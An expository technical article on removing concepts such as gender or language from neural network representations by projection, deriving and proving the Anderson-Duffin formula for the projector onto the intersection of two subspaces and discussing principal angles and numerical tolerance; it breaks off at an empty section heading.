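# Projecting onto the intersection of two subspaces, and removing a concept from a model's representations

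## Subspaces, projectors and what it means to remove a concept

Concept removal means editing a neural network's internal vectors so that they no longer carry a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender or the language of a sentence. At each layer, the network turns a word, sentence or image into a vector of d numbers, called the input's representation at that layer, where d is usually between a few hundred and several thousand. Many concepts seem to occupy only a small part of the space of these vectors, so an edit can delete that part and leave the rest alone. Researchers do this to keep a classifier from relying on a protected attribute, or to find out whether a model uses a concept. Often they need to consider two such parts at once, either to delete two concepts or to delete one and keep another. The calculation then depends on the intersection of two subspaces, which is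 the set of vectors that lie in both.

### Subspaces and projectors

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the origin alone, the lines and planes through the origin, and the whole space. The orthogonal complement of a subspace is the set of all vectors perpendicular to it. For instance, the orthogonal complement of a horizontal plane through the origin is the vertical line through the origin.

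A projector is a square matrix P that moves every vector into a subspace and leaves vectors already in it unchanged, so PP = P. *Projectors*, a section of an online linear algebra textbook, compares this to a light casting a shadow on a plane, where projecting the shadow again doesn't change it. When the light falls at right angles to the plane, the projector is orthogonal. An orthogonal projector is symmetric and sends each vector to the nearest point in the subspace.

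In two dimensions, the orthogonal projector P onto the line through the origin and (1, 1) has ½ in all four entries. It sends (3, 1) to (2, 2), leaving a remainder of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the line. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity, computes this remainder and is the orthogonal projector onto the line's orthogonal complement. An oblique projector instead moves points onto a subspace along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) projects onto the horizontal axis and sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), although the nearest point on the axis is the origin.

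The orthogonal projector onto a subspace is P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where the columns of A form a basis of the subspace. If the basis vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the formula simplifies to P = UUᵀ, where U has those vectors as its columns.

Any matrix W that acts on representations has a row space, which contains all linear combinations of its rows, and a null space, which contains every x for which Wx = 0. Each is the orthogonal complement of the other. If W has the single row (1, 2, 2), its row space is the line through the origin and (1, 2, 2), and its null space is the plane x + 2y + 2z = 0. A classifier that computes Wx depends only on the part of x in the row space. Projecting x onto the null space removes that part, so the classifier then computes zero for every x.

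The Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse W† inverts the matrix W where possible and is zero elsewhere. For example, a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 5 and 0 has no inverse, but its pseudoinverse has diagonal entries 1/5 and 0. The pseudoinverse of the row (1, 2, 2) is the same vector written as a column and divided by 9. The product W†W is the orthogonal projector onto the row space of W, and AA† is the orthogonal projector onto the column space of A. AA† is still this projector when the columns of A are linearly dependent and AᵀA therefore has no inverse.

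### Why a concept may lie in a subspace

The idea grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. In some models "king" minus "queen" comes close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector changes the gender of many words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces how this observation led to the broader claim that networks represent features as directions. One conjectured reason is that directions are easy to read. Layers multiply their inputs by matrices, so a later layer can read a concept that lies along a direction with a single dot product. The survey calls this explanation largely speculative.

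Studies have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude and longitude of places. Others have found days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a spiral, so not every feature is a direction. A circle still fits in a two-dimensional subspace, though not in a single direction. Similarly, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAxBench* that one direction is often enough for a binary concept such as refusal, but that concepts with many instances, such as animals or countries, may need several.

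The results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a concept from representations, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. Even that result shows only that the information can be read from the representations. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

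### Estimating the subspace

Most of this literature starts the history of editing concepts by projection with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). Using 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the principal components of the differences, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, in order of size. The first component explained most of the variance, and they treated it as the gender direction g. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the component along g and rescaled the result to length one. They kept the component along g for words such as "queen".

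Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on three standard benchmarks of embedding quality barely changed. The analogy test was lenient, because it looked for bias along much the same direction that the edit had deleted. A 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, cited in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), found that such methods only hid the bias.

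There are three common ways to estimate a concept's subspace. One is to take the principal components of paired differences. A simpler one is to take the difference between the mean representations of two classes. With k classes, the differences between means span at most k − 1 dimensions. The third is to train a linear probe and take the row space of its weight matrix, or the few strongest directions in it.

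The estimators can give the same direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows that with matched pairs, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The leading principal component of the differences, computed without first subtracting their mean, approaches that same direction when the separation between classes outweighs the scatter. But a principal component has no natural sign, so someone must decide which way along it means "more of the concept". *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) adds that earlier work often found the mean difference better at recovering directions.

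Probe weights can point in a completely different direction from the difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the direction that best reads a concept from the direction in which representations move when the concept changes. Probe weights estimate the first, and the difference of means estimates the second.

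Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in both coordinates and a correlation of ½ between them. Although the means differ only in the first coordinate, the best linear probe weights the coordinates 2 to −1, because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels part of the noise in the first. Projecting out (2, −1) leaves the class means about 0.9 apart, so a new probe can still predict the class. Projecting out (1, 0) instead makes the means coincide.

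### Erasure and attenuation

Let M be the estimated concept subspace and P its orthogonal projector. The edit replaces a representation x by

x′ = x − λPx.

Erasure sets λ = 1 and removes the whole component in M. Attenuation uses a λ between 0 and 1 and shrinks the component to 1 − λ times its original size. If M is the horizontal axis and x = (4, 1), erasure gives (0, 1), and attenuation with λ = ½ gives (2, 1).

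Erasure is irreversible, since (4, 1) and (9, 1) both end at (0, 1), but attenuation can be undone by adding λ/(1 − λ) times Px′ to x′. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) accordingly notes that any λ below 1 preserves linear separability in principle. A probe trained after the edit can use larger weights to compensate. Attenuation still affects the model's later layers, because their weights stay fixed and they receive a weaker signal.

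Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this graded control in *When Less Language is More*. They weaken the language component of representations in a model's middle layers, then put it back in higher layers so that the model still answers in the right language. Putting a component back corresponds to a negative λ in the formula.

### Linear guardedness

The usual criterion for successful removal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues define it by accuracy, with the most common class as the constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) defines it by loss, a penalty for prediction errors. Under this definition, a representation is linearly guarded if, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant.

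They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so the average is the same for every class. Since the loss is convex, always predicting that average does at least as well as the linear predictor. An equivalent condition is zero covariance between every coordinate of the representation and every class label.

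The theorem implies that erasure by orthogonal projection, x − Px, guards the concept if and only if M contains all the differences between class means. With two classes, M needs only one direction, which is why Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues could propose a single projection along the difference of means in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022).

Their caveat about outliers shows where the two definitions differ. Suppose every member of class A is at 0 on a line, while nine tenths of class B are at −1 and the remaining tenth at 9. Both means are 0, so the loss-based criterion holds, but a threshold at −½ still classifies 95% of cases correctly if the classes are equally large.

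A nonlinear reader may still recover a concept that is linearly guarded. If one class is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and another around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, their means are equal, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) call this the central weakness of linear methods. Fel and colleagues found that a quadratic reader could recover information from vision models after linear erasure.

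In practice, erasure can fall far short of even the linear criterion. Punglia and colleagues estimated language subspaces from one set of translated mathematics problems and erased them from representations of another. In three of four models, one of these edits cut the accuracy of probes trained before it to between 24 and 36%. Probes trained afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. A drop in an existing probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the information has gone. The change of data may partly explain the result, since subspaces fitted to the class means of one corpus need not contain the differences between class means in another.

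A signal can survive even when the estimate of M is correct. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a space with one axis for whether a verb is singular or plural and another for which verb it is. If "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the verb's identity reveals its number. Erasing the number axis is the correct edit, but it leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would require erasing the verb's identity too.

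### Three roles for an intersection

Let M and N be two subspaces with projectors P and Q and complements M⊥ and N⊥. An edit can use an intersection in three ways, with very different results.

The intersection can be the space that the edit keeps. To remove both concepts, we keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥, the vectors perpendicular to both subspaces. This removes every vector in M, every vector in N, and every sum of the two. Ravfogel and colleagues do this when they keep the intersection of the null spaces of successive gender classifiers.

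The edit can instead remove the intersection M ∩ N, which deletes only what the two subspaces share. This is useful when M and N are estimates of the same concept from different datasets, each estimate includes different accidental directions, and only the shared part seems trustworthy.

The last use of the intersection is to protect information. If M carries a concept to erase and N carries information that must stay intact, the edit removes M ∩ N⊥, the vectors in M that are perpendicular to N, which leaves vectors in N unchanged.

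One identity connects keeping with removing:

(M ∩ N)⊥ = M⊥ + N⊥.

The orthogonal complement of M ∩ N is M⊥ + N⊥, the set of all vectors formed by adding a vector in M⊥ to a vector in N⊥. Removing M ∩ N therefore keeps M⊥ + N⊥. This sum is generally much larger than M⊥ ∩ N⊥, so keeping only M⊥ ∩ N⊥ by mistake would remove much more than intended.

A four-dimensional example shows this. Let M be the set of vectors that are zero outside coordinates 1 and 2, and let N be the set of vectors that are zero outside coordinates 2 and 3. Their intersection is the set of vectors that are zero outside coordinate 2. Every vector in M or N is zero in coordinate 4. The starting vector is x = (5, 7, 4, 2).

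| Edit | Coordinates removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Remove M ∩ N | 2 | (5, 0, 4, 2) |
| Remove M ∩ N⊥, protecting N | 1 | (0, 7, 4, 2) |

The example is easy because both subspaces line up with the coordinate axes, which estimated subspaces rarely do. Let M be the line through (1, 0) and N the line through (1, 1), which meet at 45 degrees. They share only the origin, so removing M ∩ N changes nothing, while keeping only M⊥ ∩ N⊥ removes the whole plane.

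Taken literally, protecting N also fails, because no nonzero vector of M is perpendicular to N. A workable substitute is to remove the component of (1, 0) perpendicular to N, which is (½, −½). This leaves vectors in N unchanged, but (1, 0) becomes (½, ½) rather than zero.

When two subspaces in thousands of dimensions are not aligned with the coordinate axes, we can't find their intersection by looking at the coordinates. We have to compute it from the projectors P and Q. Anderson and Duffin gave an explicit formula for this in 1969, according to *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* (2023).

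## The formula for the intersection projector

For any two subspaces M and N of a finite-dimensional space, with orthogonal projectors P and Q, the orthogonal projector onto M ∩ N is

Π = 2P(P + Q)†Q.

W. N. Anderson and R. J. Duffin published this formula in *Series and Parallel Addition of Matrices* (1969). The older expression for Π was the limit of applying P and Q alternately. Ben-Israel and Greville (2003), in *Generalized Inverses*, recount that Paul Halmos included finding Π as a problem in a book of exercises and apparently didn't believe it had an explicit answer. They offer the formula as their best example of something nobody could do without a generalized inverse such as †.

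In the earlier four-dimensional example, M covers coordinates 1 and 2 and N covers coordinates 2 and 3. So P is diagonal with entries (1, 1, 0, 0), Q is diagonal with entries (0, 1, 1, 0), and P + Q is diagonal with entries (1, 2, 1, 0). The pseudoinverse of P + Q has entries (1, ½, 1, 0). Multiplying it by P on the left and Q on the right leaves ½ in the second entry and 0 elsewhere. Doubling this gives the projector onto coordinate 2. The product PQ gives the same answer here, but the formula also works when P and Q do not commute.

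### Where the formula comes from

Two resistors of r₁ and r₂ ohms in parallel act as one resistor of r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) ohms, so 3 ohms and 6 ohms combine to 2 ohms. Anderson and Duffin defined the parallel sum of two matrices by analogy:

A : B = A(A + B)†B.

They took A and B to be positive semidefinite, which means symmetric with x·Ax ≥ 0 for every x. The analogy is exact for networks of resistors with n pairs of terminals, where an impedance matrix converts the n currents into the n voltages. Antezana, Corach and Stojanoff explain in *Bilateral Shorted Operators and Parallel Sums* that connecting two networks with impedance matrices A and B in parallel produces a network with impedance matrix A : B.

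An orthogonal projector is positive semidefinite, so P can serve as an impedance matrix. It has a resistance of 1 ohm in every direction inside M and zero resistance in directions perpendicular to M. In a direction that M and N share, two 1-ohm resistances in parallel give ½ ohm, which is why the formula needs the factor 2. In a direction in M that is perpendicular to N, 1 ohm is in parallel with a short circuit, so the total resistance is zero.

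Slanted directions need a different argument, based on power. A current x through a parallel connection splits into y and z, with y + z = x, in the way that dissipates the least power. Ben-Israel and Greville give the corresponding description of the parallel sum, due to Morley, in which x·(A : B)x is the minimum of y·Ay + z·Bz over all such splits. For the projectors P and Q, y·Ay + z·Bz becomes |Py|² + |Qz|².

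Let M be the horizontal axis in the plane and N the line through the origin and (1, 1). The current (3, 1) can split into (0, 4), which is perpendicular to M, and (3, −3), which is perpendicular to N. Neither part dissipates any power. Every vector in the plane splits this way, so P : Q is zero. This is correct because the two lines share only the origin, so the projector onto their intersection is also zero.

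In higher dimensions, a current flows without loss exactly when it lies in M⊥ + N⊥, which is the orthogonal complement of M ∩ N. For a current x in M ∩ N, the loss is smallest when the current splits in half, and it equals |x/2|² + |x/2|² = ½|x|². The parallel sum is therefore half the intersection projector.

The resistor analogy can mislead. The combined resistance of two ordinary resistors in parallel is also (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)⁻¹, and Ben-Israel and Greville, crediting Rao and Mitra, list the matrix version (A† + B†)† as a definition of the parallel sum. This agrees with A(A + B)†B when both matrices are invertible but can fail for projectors. If P and Q project onto the two axes of the plane, (P† + Q†)† is the identity matrix, but the axes share only the origin, so the projector onto their intersection is zero. The formula fails because a short circuit has infinite conductance, whereas the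 pseudoinverse of zero is zero.

*Zero-Preserving Iso-spectral Flows Based on Parallel Sums* uses a definition of the parallel sum that differs from Anderson and Duffin's by a factor of 2, so anyone copying a formula has to check which definition it uses.

The formula also requires projectors as its inputs. For positive semidefinite matrices in general, the range of A : B (the set of vectors it can output) is still the intersection of the ranges of A and B, but the scale is wrong. If A multiplies a shared direction by 3 and B multiplies it by 6, then 2(A : B) multiplies it by 4 instead of leaving it unchanged. Someone who starts from two covariance matrices should first replace each matrix A with AA†, the projector onto its range.

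### The proof

Anderson and Schreiber, in *The infimum of two projections*, gave a short proof that also covers many infinite-dimensional cases. It shows that the matrix 2P(P + Q)†Q is symmetric, maps every vector into the intersection, and leaves vectors already there unchanged.

Write T for P + Q. The proof needs one fact about T, which is that TT† and T†T both equal the orthogonal projector onto M + N. Since T is symmetric, T† has the same eigenvectors, with the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, so both products equal the projector onto the range of T. To find this range, suppose Tx = 0. Then

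0 = x·Tx = x·Px + x·Qx = |Px|² + |Qx|²,

so Px and Qx are both zero and x is perpendicular to M and to N. The null space of T is therefore M⊥ ∩ N⊥, and its range is the orthogonal complement of that, M + N. Because N lies inside M + N, it follows that TT†Q = Q and QT†T = Q.

Symmetry comes next. Writing out T in the last two equations gives

PT†Q + QT†Q = Q = QT†P + QT†Q,

and subtracting QT†Q from both sides leaves PT†Q = QT†P. Ben-Israel and Greville argue this way, while Anderson and Schreiber reach the same identity by expanding (T − Q)T†(T − P). Transposing PT†Q reverses the order of its factors and produces QT†P, so the matrix equals its own transpose.

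Every vector PT†Qx lies in M ∩ N. It lies in M because P is applied last. By the same identity, it equals QT†Px, so it also lies in N.

Finally, take a vector x that is already in M ∩ N. Both projectors leave it unchanged, so Tx = Px + Qx = 2x and hence T†x = ½x. This gives

2PT†Qx = 2PT†x = Px = x.

Applying the matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the first application maps the vector into M ∩ N and the second leaves it unchanged. A symmetric matrix with this property is an orthogonal projector, so this matrix is the orthogonal projector onto M ∩ N.

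Ben-Israel and Greville finish differently. They write H = 2PT†Q as PT†Q + QT†P and multiply on the left by Π, the projector onto M ∩ N. This doesn't change H, because its outputs already lie in M ∩ N. Since ΠP = ΠQ = Π, the sum becomes ΠT†(P + Q). The factor T†(P + Q) is the projector onto M + N, which contains M ∩ N, so the product is Π and therefore H = Π.

### The condition in infinite dimensions

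Anderson and Schreiber worked in Hilbert space, where vectors may have infinitely many coordinates. Their theorem assumes that M, N and M + N are all closed, meaning that each contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. They proved that, for closed M and N, M + N is closed exactly when the angle between M and N, ignoring their intersection, is positive. In symbols, there is some δ > 0 such that |x·y| ≤ (1 − δ)|x||y| for every x in M and y in N that are both perpendicular to M ∩ N.

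The condition can fail when infinitely many angles shrink towards zero. Take infinitely many mutually perpendicular planes and draw two lines in each, with an angle of 1/k radians between the lines in the k-th plane. Let M contain the first line from every plane and N the second. The two subspaces share only the origin, but the angles between them get arbitrarily close to zero, so the inverse of P + Q on its range is unbounded. The later paper *Parallel sum* proves the formula A(A + B)†B for a class of operators without assuming that the range of A + B is closed.

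In finite dimensions every subspace is closed, so the formula holds for any two subspaces of a model's representations.

### Two planes that share a line

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the coordinate vectors in three dimensions. Let M be the span of e₁ and e₂, and let N be the span of e₁ and v = cosθ e₂ + sinθ e₃. These planes share the line through e₁ and meet at an angle θ, which for now is between 0 and 90 degrees. The formula should return e₁e₁ᵀ, the matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

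Write c for cosθ and s for sinθ. P is diagonal with entries (1, 1, 0), and Q = e₁e₁ᵀ + vvᵀ. Both matrices treat the first coordinate separately from the other two. In the first coordinate P + Q equals 2. In the second and third coordinates, the three matrices are:

| Matrix | Row for e₂ | Row for e₃ |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (c², cs) | (cs, s²) |
| P + Q | (1 + c², cs) | (cs, s²) |

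The determinant of the last block is (1 + c²)s² − c²s² = s². It isn't zero, so the block has an ordinary inverse, with rows

(1, −c/s) and (−c/s, (1 + c²)/s²).

Multiplying this inverse by P on the left keeps only the row (1, −c/s). Multiplying that row by the block of Q gives c² − (c/s)cs = 0 in the first position and cs − (c/s)s² = 0 in the second, so the whole block is zero. In the first coordinate the formula gives 2 × 1 × ½ × 1 = 1, so the result is e₁e₁ᵀ.

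The block cancels because P deletes e₃. Q sends e₃ to sv, so (P + Q)e₃ = sv. The inverse of P + Q therefore sends v to e₃/s, which P deletes. For example, let c = 0.8, s = 0.6 and x = (5, 7, 4). Q sends x to (5, 6.4, 4.8), the inverse of P + Q sends that to (2.5, 0, 13.3), and applying P and doubling gives (5, 0, 0). Applying P directly after Q would give (5, 6.4, 0), which isn't in N.

The answer is the same for every positive θ, though the largest entry of the inverse grows like 1/s² as θ approaches 0. At θ = 0 the planes coincide, so their intersection is a plane instead of a line, and the determinant is zero. The block of P + Q is then diagonal with entries (2, 0), its pseudoinverse is diagonal with entries (½, 0), and the formula returns P.

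### Intersection as a null space

A different expression for Π starts from the complementary projectors. Let

S = (I − P) + (I − Q).

The first term measures how far a vector is from M and the second how far it is from N. A vector is in M ∩ N exactly when Sx = 0, and so

Π = I − SS†.

In one direction this is immediate, because both terms send a shared vector to zero. In the other direction, suppose Sx = 0. Then

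0 = x·Sx = |(I − P)x|² + |(I − Q)x|².

The two squares are nonnegative and sum to zero, so both are zero. Then x = Px = Qx, so x lies in both subspaces. SS† is the projector onto the range of S, and because S is symmetric, I − SS† is the projector onto the null space of S. A subspace has only one orthogonal projector, so I − SS† equals 2P(P + Q)†Q.

Ben-Israel and Greville credit the null-space identity for two subspaces to Lent and Afriat, and prove it by comparing the lengths of vectors. If Sx = 0, then Px + Qx = 2x. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, so Px and Qx can add up to 2x only if both are as long as x. An orthogonal projection preserves a vector's length only if it leaves the vector unchanged, so Px = Qx = x.

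Since S = 2I − (P + Q), the null space of S, which is the intersection, consists of the vectors that P + Q doubles. The largest eigenvalue that a sum of two orthogonal projectors can have is 2. In the example with two planes, the eigenvalues of P + Q are 2, 1 + cosθ and 1 − cosθ. Only the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 lie in the intersection, but 1 + cosθ approaches 2 as θ approaches 0.

The argument with squares works for any number of subspaces. Let P₁, …, Pₖ be their projectors and choose any positive weights λ₁, …, λₖ. Then the intersection of all k subspaces is the null space of

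S = λ₁(I − P₁) + … + λₖ(I − Pₖ),

because a sum of positive semidefinite matrices sends x·Sx to zero only where every term does. *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* takes this weighted version from a 2015 paper by Ben-Israel. The weights change the nonzero eigenvalues of S but not its null space. If every weight is 1/k, then S is the identity minus the average of the projectors, so a vector lies in all k subspaces exactly when the average projector leaves it unchanged.

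The Anderson-Duffin formula applies to only two subspaces at a time. To include a third, one can apply it again, replacing P with Π and Q with the third projector. *The splitting algorithms by Ryu, by Malitsky-Tam, and by Campoy* (2022) also includes a corollary for three subspaces. With dozens of subspaces, a single sum is simpler than applying the formula repeatedly.

Ravfogel and colleagues have this problem when they intersect the null spaces of many gender classifiers. If Pᵢ projects onto the null space of classifier i, then I − Pᵢ projects onto its row space. They add the row-space projectors and find the null space of the sum, which avoids the rounding errors that build up from multiplying many projectors.

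Suppose two classifiers in three dimensions have weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Their row-space projectors add up to the matrix S with rows (1.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its null space is the third coordinate axis, which is perpendicular to both weight vectors. SS† is diagonal with entries (1, 1, 0), so I − SS† keeps only the third coordinate.

The pseudoinverse is needed because S itself isn't a projector. The two row spaces aren't orthogonal, so the sum counts some directions more than once. Subtracting Sx from x = (1, 0, 0) would give (−0.5, −0.5, 0), which both classifiers can still detect. Subtracting SS†x instead correctly gives zero. A third classifier with weights (2, 0, 0) would change S but not SS†, since its row space is the same as the first classifier's.

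### Subtracting from one projector

Odell, Hahn and Piziak (2000), in *Constructing projections on sums and intersections*, derived several more formulas. One of them starts with all of M and subtracts the part that doesn't belong to N:

Π = P − KK†, where K = P(I − Q).

K takes a vector's component perpendicular to N and projects it onto M. Its range therefore lies inside M, and KK† is the projector onto that range. A vector m in M is perpendicular to the range of K exactly when Kᵀm = (I − Q)Pm = 0. Since Pm = m, this condition reduces to (I − Q)m = 0, which holds exactly when m is also in N. Subtracting KK† from P therefore gives the projector onto M ∩ N.

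In the two-planes example, the line perpendicular to N runs through (0, −s, c). Projecting this line onto M gives the line through e₂, so KK† = e₂e₂ᵀ. Subtracting this from P leaves e₁e₁ᵀ.

Baksalary and Trenkler (2008), in *An alternative approach to characterize the commutativity of orthogonal projectors*, give the formula as P − PK†. This equals P − KK† because every output of K† lies in the range of Kᵀ = (I − Q)P, which is inside N⊥. Hence (I − Q)K† = K†, and PK† = P(I − Q)K† = KK†. They also give the projector onto M + N as P + LL†, where L = (I − P)Q. The term LL† adds to M what remains of N after its component in M is removed.

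Replacing Q with I − Q in the formula for Π gives the projector onto M ∩ N⊥, the part of M that is perpendicular to N. K then becomes PQ, and the projector is P − (PQ)(PQ)†. All three ways of using an intersection in an edit now have an explicit matrix:

| Edit | Matrix that multiplies x |
|---|---|
| Keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | I − (P + Q)(P + Q)† |
| Remove M ∩ N | I − 2P(P + Q)†Q |
| Remove M ∩ N⊥, protecting N | I − P + (PQ)(PQ)† |

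For the two planes with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the first matrix is zero, because M + N is the whole space. The second removes the first coordinate. The third is the identity, because M then contains no nonzero vector perpendicular to N; it removes e₂ only at 90 degrees.

We can find the dimension of the intersection before computing any of these matrices. Baksalary and Trenkler give it as rank(P) + rank(Q) − rank(P + Q), which is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 for the two planes. The trace of Π, the sum of its diagonal entries, must equal this dimension.

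They also write both projectors in a basis that begins with a basis of M, which suggests a faster calculation when M has few dimensions. Let the columns of U be r perpendicular vectors of length one that span M, and let A be the r × r matrix UᵀQU. For any list a of r coefficients, a·Aa is the squared length of Q(Ua). Q(Ua) is as long as Ua exactly when Ua is in N, so the shared vectors are the vectors Ua for which Aa = a. If M has two dimensions in a model with 4,096-dimensional representations, finding the intersection requires the eigenvectors of a 2 × 2 matrix instead of the pseudoinverse of a 4,096 × 4,096 one. For the two planes, A is diagonal with entries 1 and cos²θ, and the eigenvalue 1 belongs to the shared direction e₁.

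## Near-intersections and numerical error

Researchers estimate concept subspaces from finite data, so two estimates of the same direction almost never coincide. Two lines that differ by a thousandth of a degree share only the origin, so the formulas for the exact intersection return zero. A practical procedure has to measure how close two subspaces come and set a threshold for treating nearby directions as shared.

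### Principal angles

The principal angles compare M and N one pair of directions at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in M and a unit vector in N. Let u₁ and w₁ be a pair that forms this angle. The second is the smallest angle between a vector of M perpendicular to u₁ and a vector of N perpendicular to w₁. We continue this way until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The number of angles equal to zero is the dimension of M ∩ N. In the earlier example of two planes that share a line, the principal angles are 0 and θ.

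If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span M, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span N, then the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of all the principal angles between M and N. The product PQ has the same nonzero singular values.

The smallest nonzero principal angle, called the Friedrichs angle, largely determines how hard the intersection is to compute. Reich and Zalas (2023) point out in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* that this angle is always positive in finitely many dimensions. However, it can still be tiny.

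### Breaking two projectors into pairs of lines

Paul Halmos proved that any two projectors can be split into pairs of projectors onto lines, each pair in its own plane. *On Kahn's flow conjecture* (Keevash, 2026) gives a short proof.

Restricted to M, the matrix PQP has the same eigenvalues as the earlier matrix UᵀQU. A unit eigenvector u in M at angle θ to N has eigenvalue ‖Qu‖² = cos²θ. The eigenvalue is again 1 for directions shared by M and N, and it is 0 for those in M ∩ N⊥.

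Every other eigenvector u in M has an eigenvalue c², where c = cosθ is strictly between 0 and 1. With s = sinθ, Qu = c²u + csv, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to M. The plane of u and v meets M in the line through u, and meets N in the line through w = cu + sv. On this plane, P and Q have the same 2 × 2 blocks as in the two-planes example, with u and v in place of e₂ and e₃. Planes that come from different eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other. The remaining directions can be chosen so that each one either lies in M or is perpendicular to it, and likewise for N.

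On one of these planes, P + Q has trace 2 and determinant s² = (1 + c)(1 − c), so its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. The eigenvector for 1 + c is the bisector of the two lines. For the whole space, the eigenvalues are:

| Part of the space | Eigenvalues of P + Q |
|---|---|
| M ∩ N | 2 |
| A pair of lines at angle θ | 1 + cosθ and 1 − cosθ |
| M ∩ N⊥ and M⊥ ∩ N | 1 |
| M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | 0 |

When a pair of principal directions, one from each subspace, is 10 degrees apart, the corresponding eigenvalues of the sum of the two projection matrices are 1.985 and 0.015. The first is easy to mistake for 2, the eigenvalue of a direction the subspaces share, and the second for 0, the eigenvalue of a direction orthogonal to both.

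Fukui, Valois and colleagues (2024) use these eigenvectors in *Second-order difference subspace* to follow how the subspace describing a moving body changes over time. They warn that eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 0 and 1 are unstable. When they compute the difference between two subspaces, they discard those whose eigenvalues are within δ of 0 or 1, where δ is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. The small eigenvalue is 1 − cosθ, so a δ of 10⁻³ excludes angles below about 2.6 degrees, and a δ of 10⁻⁶ excludes angles below about 0.08 degrees.

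### How many dimensions two subspaces share

Let M have dimension k and N dimension l. Since M + N has at most d dimensions, the earlier rank formula implies that M and N share at least k + l − d dimensions. In general position, meaning without exact coincidences, they share max(0, k + l − d) dimensions, or max(0, 2k − d) if both have dimension k. For example, two planes through the origin usually share a line in three dimensions but only the origin in four.

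Two estimated 20-dimensional concept subspaces in 4,096 dimensions share only the zero vector unless their 40 basis vectors are linearly dependent, which has probability zero when the estimation errors have a continuous distribution. The exact formula therefore returns the zero matrix, and the edit removes nothing, even if the true concept subspaces overlap.

The same count applies to the other two edits:

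| Edit | Dimensions removed in general position | For k = l = 20, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep M⊥ ∩ N⊥ | min(d, k + l) | 40 |
| Remove M ∩ N | max(0, k + l − d) | 0 |
| Remove M ∩ N⊥, protecting N | max(0, k − l) | 0 |

Intersecting null spaces avoids an empty answer, because two null spaces of dimension d − 1 always share at least d − 2 dimensions, which is 4,094 here. But it can remove too much. If M and N are two estimates of the same direction, 10 degrees apart, projecting onto M⊥ ∩ N⊥ removes the whole plane they span. One direction in that plane is close to the concept, and the perpendicular direction comes mostly from the difference between the estimates.

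The protecting edit fails for a less obvious reason. Unrelated subspaces in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of M may be nearly in N⊥ without any of it being exactly there. Sergazinov, Taeb and Gaynanova (2024), in *A spectral method for multi-view subspace learning using the product of projections*, use a result from random matrix theory that says how nearly. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, with q = k/d below ½ and d large, the largest cosine between them is about

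2√(q(1 − q)).

If M and N are random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine between a direction in M and a direction in N is about 0.14, so the closest pair of directions is about 82 degrees apart. Every direction in M is then within about 8 degrees of N⊥, the orthogonal complement of N. The exact intersection M ∩ N⊥ contains only the zero vector, but a calculation with a tolerance slightly above 8 degrees returns a subspace with all 20 dimensions.

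Larger subspaces come closer by chance. The smallest angle between two random 500-dimensional subspaces of the same space is about 49 degrees, and it reaches zero at q = ½. The formula also assumes that every direction is equally likely. If a model's representations varied mostly within 400 dimensions, the smallest angle between unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces would be about 64 degrees, so 82 degrees would be a misleading baseline.

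### Alternating projections

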